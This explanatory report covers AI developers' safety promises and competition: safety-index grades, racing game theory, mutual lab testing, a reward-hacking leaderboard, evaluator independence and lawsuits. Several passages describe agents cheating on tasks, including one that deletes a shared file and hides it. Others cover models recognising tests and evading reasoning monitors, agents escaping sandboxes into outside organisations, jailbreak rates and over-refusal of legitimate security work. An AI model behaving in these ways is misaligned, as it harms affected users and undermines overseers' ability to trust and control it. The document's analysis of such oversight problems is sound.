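Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic is trying out 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long, which gives a rough measure of how far it will go alone. In June it had warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported. OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable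 AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of its proposal.

### An outside grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI developers in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers assigned grades across 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They relied mostly on public documents and on a survey that five of the nine companies completed.

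eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported scores of 2.66 (a C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 (a C) for OpenAI and 2.01 (a C) for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. The industry scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping extremely capable systems under control.

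The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The policy texts support this finding for Anthropic and OpenAI. Circumstances specific to one company can't easily explain why all four retreated from the same promise. Competition is an obvious possible cause, but the companies may also have found that their early thresholds were badly designed.

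The overall grades are less reliable than this finding. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add safeguards to suit their own needs. The reviewers included prominent researchers, such as Stuart Russell, who are very worried about advanced AI, and a different panel might have been more lenient. The index also partly measures how much companies disclose. All three companies that failed had ignored the survey, and they may have had little to report or been marked down for not responding. A grade for a company's policies also does not measure how safely its models behave in use.

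Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that they had shown little interest in taking part at first. He is not a neutral judge of his own index, but the response rate is some evidence that developers care about their grades. Crash-test ratings had a stronger effect on carmakers because a poor result pointed to a particular part of the car, while a C+ across 37 indicators doesn't show a developer as clearly what to fix.

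### Why a careful developer might hurry

Anthropic's collective action problem is an old idea. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set it out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. Careful development takes time and money, and the delay matters more if the first company to build something gains a lasting advantage. Each developer may therefore be less careful than it would like to be, even if all of them would prefer everyone to be careful.

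The table puts invented numbers on this. Each is what a developer gains, given its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 6 | 1 |
| Developer hurries | 7 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one over slowing down, so both hurry and get 2 when they could have had 6.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and four correspond to numbers in the table. Developers are more likely to cooperate if they gain more when all are careful (the 6), lose less by being the only careful one (the 1), gain less by taking advantage of a careful rival (the 7), or do worse when everyone hurries (the 2). The fifth factor is trust that the rival will be careful.

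A race to the top would have to change these numbers. Suppose that staff and customers desert a developer that hurries while its rival is careful, so that the 7 becomes a 4. Being careful is now the best response to a careful rival, but hurrying is still the best response to one that hurries. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, then care pays when

6p + 1(1 − p) > 4p + 2(1 − p),

which means when p is more than a third. If being the only careful developer were a disaster, worth −2 instead of 1, p would have to be more than two thirds. So even when good behaviour earns a reward, a developer that distrusts its rivals may still hurry. Anthropic's second commitment, to be careful if all its competitors are, makes sense in a game like this one, but only if it can find out what they are doing.

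The argument works only if coming first is an advantage, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, which they consider a worst case and don't believe. They warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Something like this may have happened in February 2026, when Anthropic loosened its promise because it expected others to race.

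### Racing in an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each.

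A player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the maximum set for the player's group (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn 68 each before setbacks. After setbacks, they would average about 61 in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Pairs in the two riskier groups would therefore earn much less by always choosing Unsafe than by always choosing Safe, yet people in all three groups often chose Unsafe.

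The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' choices would depend on their general attitude to risk. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level with their opponent, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as if the opponent had just chosen Safe. For example, a 50% chance of switching after the opponent chose Safe would rise to about 65% after the opponent chose Unsafe.

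The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe, as the paper's title claims, is much weaker than the evidence for copying. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates weakly suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

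Even the copying result came from an unplanned analysis, and the researchers caution that it does not prove that one player's move caused the other's. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely they would have played without one. The players were members of the public risking only their own winnings, whereas a developer's accident can hurt strangers. Nothing in the game rewarded a reputation for safety, so it could test for a race to the bottom but not for a race to the top. Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute.

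### Do buyers reward safety?

The best-known sign that safety promises survive competitive pressure came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the following days.

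The app is free to download, and its chart position doesn't measure how long people kept using Claude or whether they paid for it. Many of the people who downloaded it may have been reacting to the publicity or to the Trump administration. The refusal was also about how a customer might use the model, not whether the model was safe. A week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models, which evidently did not put these users off, though most had probably never heard of it. If users reward the stands they read about in the news and don't notice changes in policy, a developer gains more from a public refusal than from a strict safety framework.

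The Pentagon was also a customer, and it punished Anthropic for refusing. Within hours it had a deal with OpenAI, which said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. A developer that refuses a customer can lose the business without preventing the use it objected to.

Evidence on business customers is mostly indirect. Amodei writes that customers "sometimes" respond to responsible practices as recruits do. But complaints to developers are often about too much caution, and Anthropic responded to some of them in September by making its models interrupt users less. In Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain, businesses pay for safety only to the extent that accidents would cost them money.

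Hugging Face is a particularly awkward case because it cared about safety. It was trying to limit the damage from an AI incident, and turned to a Chinese model when Anthropic's models refused to help it analyse the attack. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker planning one.

Buyers want safeguards that don't stop legitimate work, which is different from wanting less safety. A developer could win customers by making its safeguards more accurate, but loosening them is quicker and cheaper, and the result looks the same to most customers.

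Investors seem to mind delays less than one might expect. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, less than two weeks after its first day of trading, its shares rose by about 7%. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or taken the delay as a sign that the next model was very powerful. Rumours had circulated all weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some encryption, and on December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. One day's trading isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

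The strongest pressure on Anthropic before the delay came from critics rather than customers. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared it was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Amodei's proposed waiting period falls well short of that, but Nolan presents it as an attempt to address some of their concerns.

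## Can outsiders check an AI safety claim?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. No two frontier developers had done this before, and it remains the closest AI companies have come to letting competitors inspect their products.

### Testing each other's models

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each company switched off some safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe the models rather than the exact products customers used. The table gives the main results OpenAI (2025) reported for Claude.

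| What OpenAI tested | How Claude did |
|---|---|
| Following the operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | Best of all the models, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) | Behind o3 and o4-mini |
| Not making up facts | Refused up to 70% of the questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more |
| Not scheming | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first |

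Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any model and found o3 to be the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

Both companies described the exercise in cooperative terms. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to help "establish production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers and said that labs should keep holding each other accountable. OpenAI still had some room to advertise, and mentioned several times that GPT-5, which it had released since the tests, did better on the weaknesses Anthropic had found.

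Outsiders' ability to judge jailbreak results depends heavily on the tester's goodwill. In one test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, disguised each in about 20 ways, and had software grade the answers. OpenAI's reasoning models scored slightly higher than Claude. OpenAI's researchers then read many of the supposed failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the grader, which misjudged Claude more often. In one case, a landlord asked what to tell applicants instead of his real, prejudiced reasons for rejecting them. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria such as credit and rental history, and the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak. A less friendly competitor could have published only the raw scores, and nobody without the transcripts would have known they were misleading.

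In another test, OpenAI checked whether users could persuade a model to ignore its instructions. The test favoured Claude because it reused conversations that OpenAI's testers had designed to defeat OpenAI's own models. Claude may have weaknesses that those conversations didn't test.

OpenAI left out one group of tests because the two companies structure their instructions to models differently, and it did not estimate how likely any of the behaviour was in real use. The larger limitation was that OpenAI tested Claude through the public interface that customers use. It learned nothing about Anthropic's unreleased models, monitoring or sandboxes, so an exercise like this could not have found the faults behind the break-ins of 2026.

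OpenAI called the exercise a pilot. The two companies do not appear to have published a second round, although each has since replaced all of its tested models.

### A league table for cheating

An independent tester can compare many developers at once and repeat the comparison with each new model. On December 1, 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 safety benchmarks. The benchmark that drew the most attention measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies whatever is scoring its work without doing the job properly.

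*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, running each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The table shows results for some of the 20 models.

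| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The gap between them and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order at the top is less certain. Running 25 scenarios five times each gives 125 runs, in which a cheating rate of 0.8% is one case and 4% is five. Chance could easily produce that difference. Gray Swan probably did more runs, since some scenarios seem to have several variants, but runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, so repeating them adds less information than new scenarios would.

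The scores of Google's three models differ more than most developers' scores differ from one another. The same table could therefore support the claim that "Google's agents cheat" or that "Google's agents rarely cheat". Buyers need the score of the particular model they are buying, and a developer that advertises its best model's score may mostly sell a cheaper model.

It isn't clear who paid for the cheating test. The tracker's list of changes for December 2 includes a "Meta credit" for the test, which suggests that Meta made some unspecified contribution. Gray Swan also sells protection for AI models, so it benefits when companies worry about them. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. None of this makes OpenAI's first place wrong, but outsiders can't easily rule out bias because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private. It has a good reason to, since developers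 could otherwise train their models on them.

No developer seems to have used the ranking in its advertising during the first week. The top-ranked developers had little need to, because readers could learn from headlines such as the one on *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat.

### Who pays the testers?

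Joe Bak-Coleman thinks evaluators in general are too close to the companies they evaluate. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that asked frontier developers to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He points out that the same people move between developers, evaluators and the charities that fund them. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

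*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in the forum's conflict-of-interest standard. Bak-Coleman says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. The standard also can't remove the most basic pressure on evaluators, which is that they may not get access next time if they publish a harsh report.

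The nonprofit Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It took no money from the companies and had done no paid evaluations. Employees who own shares in a developer have a financial interest in its reputation, though many of them probably donate because they are worried about AI.

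Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations captured, but he shows only that evaluators have reasons to be lenient, not that they have been. Drug trials still give reason for concern, because sponsored trials favoured the sponsor even when nobody falsified anything. Crash tests avoid this problem because insurers pay for them, but AI evaluation has no similar funder yet.

### Why a good score can mislead

Ren and colleagues' 2024 paper on safetywashing gave an early reason to distrust safety scores. It found that more capable models tended to score higher on some alignment tests, and mostly did better on TruthfulQA, which researchers used to measure honesty. But some measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had little to do with capability, and more capable models scored as less safe on a test of dangerous knowledge.

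Ren and colleagues recommended that people who design safety tests report how closely the results follow capability. This doesn't seem to have become standard practice. But many newer tests measure behavior such as deception or cheating, and a model doesn't pass these just by knowing more. Gray Swan's charts use general ability scores from another tester, Artificial Analysis, so a similar check would be possible. It would be worth doing because the two companies with the lowest cheating rates also make some of the most capable models. If the correlation were high, the low cheating rates could still be accurate, but a developer might have achieved them without much work on safety.

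Cheating is also hard to count. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that researchers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that Meta published a benchmark in October 2026 to measure how reliably AI models detect cheating. Meta collected 169 records of agents doing research tasks. The agent had really cheated in 41 of them, and Meta's researchers had inserted cheating into the other 128. A typical record was over a million characters long and contained only one command that cheated.

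Claude Opus 5, the best model at finding the cheating commands, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines how much cheating it found with how often its accusations were right. If it were equally good at both, it would miss about a third of the cheating commands, and about a third of its accusations would be false. Finding the exact command is harder than noticing that an agent cheated at some point, so Gray Swan's figures may well be more accurate than this score suggests. But if cleverer models cheat in ways that are harder to notice, their measured cheating rates will be too low. Efroni avoids the problem by planting loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

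The most serious difficulty is that models can recognise a test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). Suppose a model cheats on 10% of real jobs and 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never on tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured cheating rate will be 2%. If the next version recognises 90% of tests and otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate will fall to 1%, and the developer can announce that it has halved cheating even though the model still cheats on 10% of customers' jobs.

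A model can also look worse than it is when it recognizes a test. In Anthropic's re-creation of its worst incident, the newer models did harm only after correctly identifying their environment as simulated. But a model that is reckless whenever it identifies its environment as simulated will be dangerous when it is mistaken, as the models were in the original incidents.

### Choosing the test you win

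With enough benchmarks, almost every developer can lead on something. If five developers were equally safe and 17 tests were independent, each developer would have a 98% chance of coming first on at least one test. Real tests overlap, so the chance is lower, but a marketing department can raise it by choosing which models and competitors to include.

Anthropic and OpenAI could easily have advertised only the favorable results from their 2025 tests of each other's models. Anthropic could have said that Claude was the best at keeping to its instructions, and OpenAI that o3 was better at resisting jailbreaks. Both could have claimed to win the test for made-up facts. Claude gave fewer false answers because it often refused to answer, while OpenAI's reasoning models were more useful because they usually answered.

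A developer can also choose whether to report how often attacks succeed per attempt or per attacker. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 95% chance with Neon. Astra is safer on either measure, but "resists 98.6% of attacks" would leave customers with a very different impression from "gives way to half of persistent attackers". Composite grades such as the Future of Life Institute's index make it harder for developers to choose measures in this way.

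### What a false claim costs

US law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, asks for stronger evidence when a false claim could do more harm. If a company says that tests prove a claim, it must have tests that do. The rule also covers safety claims about AI, so a company needs evidence to advertise that "our model cheats less than any competitor's", but not for a vague claim such as "we put safety first".

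The first penalty for a misleading claim is often light. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners worked. Evolv settled by agreeing to stop making the claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine. The FTC can usually seek large fines only if a company later violates a settlement order.

California's SB 53 bans frontier developers from making misleading statements, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

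No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had criticised xAI, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that had strong hacking skills and could also work independently for long periods, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Because developers write their own rules, they can escape a charge of breaking them if the wording is unclear.

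SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many break-ins by AI agents probably fall outside this definition, so a company could leave dozens of them unreported without breaking any reporting rule.

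Two other states are adding duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Audits matter more than another reporting deadline because a company can report only the incidents it has noticed. Their value will depend on what the auditors may see and who chooses them.

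### California against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The opening of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law. It makes two kinds of accusation, which need different evidence.

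The first concerns safeguards. California says that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state could win on this point even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety. OpenAI has admitted some of the facts, including that its staff noticed agents reaching the internet in May, but it disputes what follows from them. Its spokesman told Boone that the state was singling OpenAI out for a problem every major lab had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

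The complaint's second accusation is that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them, while failing to follow its own policies. To prove this, California has to identify particular statements and show that they were likely to mislead people when OpenAI made them. OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing out that Anthropic and Google had break-ins too, unless it had disclosed the danger in its statements.

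The lawsuit has revealed an apparent gap in OpenAI's public reporting that no benchmark could have shown. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two totals may not use the same definition of an incident, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. Even so, an outsider who relied on OpenAI's public reports would have counted about a third of the total. California complains that its subpoenas produced little more than this, so even a state with legal powers has had trouble checking OpenAI's claims.

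The state wants a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each of the two OpenAI entities $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The failure to contain the agents did the damage, but the deception charge could cost OpenAI far more because courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

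Other plaintiffs are using similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on users, and its claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", to argue that they know they are endangering the public.

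That suit could discourage honesty. If a court accepts a company's frank warnings as evidence against it, the company's lawyers will want it to give fewer warnings, but a company that denies the danger risks being sued for deception. The nonprofits also don't distinguish between developers with better and worse safety reputations, so Anthropic's good reputation did not keep it from being sued.

### Could one developer sue another?

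A developer could sue a competitor over a false safety claim under the Lanham Act, the law that the makers of Tylenol and Advil used against each other. It would have to show that the competitor's advertising contained a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement mattered to buyers, and that it reduced the developer's sales or damaged its reputation. The statement could be about either company's product, such as a false claim that "Claude cheats five times as often as GPT." No frontier developer appears to have brought such a case against another over safety.

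False-advertising law would not cover much of the rivalry described so far. Amodei's memo calling OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" was a leaked internal message, not an advertisement. A researcher who calls a competitor's release "reckless" on social media is probably giving an opinion. Courts are also reluctant to settle disputes about scientific conclusions, such as whether a model is well aligned.

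The FTC can act against a claim because the company had no good evidence for it, but a competitor that sues usually has to prove the claim is false. For a claim about monitoring or sandboxes, the evidence is inside the other company. A lawsuit could force that company to hand over records, but the company could demand the same from the developer that sued, and few developers would want a rival's lawyers reading their incident logs. Weaknesses that developers share are therefore as unlikely to come out in court as in advertising.

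A cheaper route is the National Advertising Division, an industry body that rules on complaints between advertisers. Companies can ignore its rulings, but the division may then refer the case to the FTC. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, shareholders can also sue over false statements that inflated the price. They have more money at stake than most customers, but they will normally sue only after bad news has made the price fall.

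### Which claims can outsiders check?

Claims about how a rival's released model behaves are the easiest to check, because anyone can buy access and repeat the test. One blogger did so and got instructions for sarin from Grok. Claims about what happens inside a rival's company are among the hardest to check.

Outsiders can check claims about process if a company gives them the kind of access OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research. But so far, the companies have decided when to invite reviewers and what to show them, and the reviews have not covered the new safeguards. Mandatory audits could change this, but the first are more than a year away.

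Promises to pause or add safeguards are public, so anyone can see when a company rewrites them. It is harder to tell whether a company has kept a promise, because the company itself usually measures whether a model has reached the threshold that triggers the promise and interprets the wording.

Outsiders can check a developer's claims about outcomes only when someone other than the developer notices the harm. Hugging Face found its intruders, but two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not notice them. Outsiders cannot confirm that a developer has had no further incidents until auditors can search its records.
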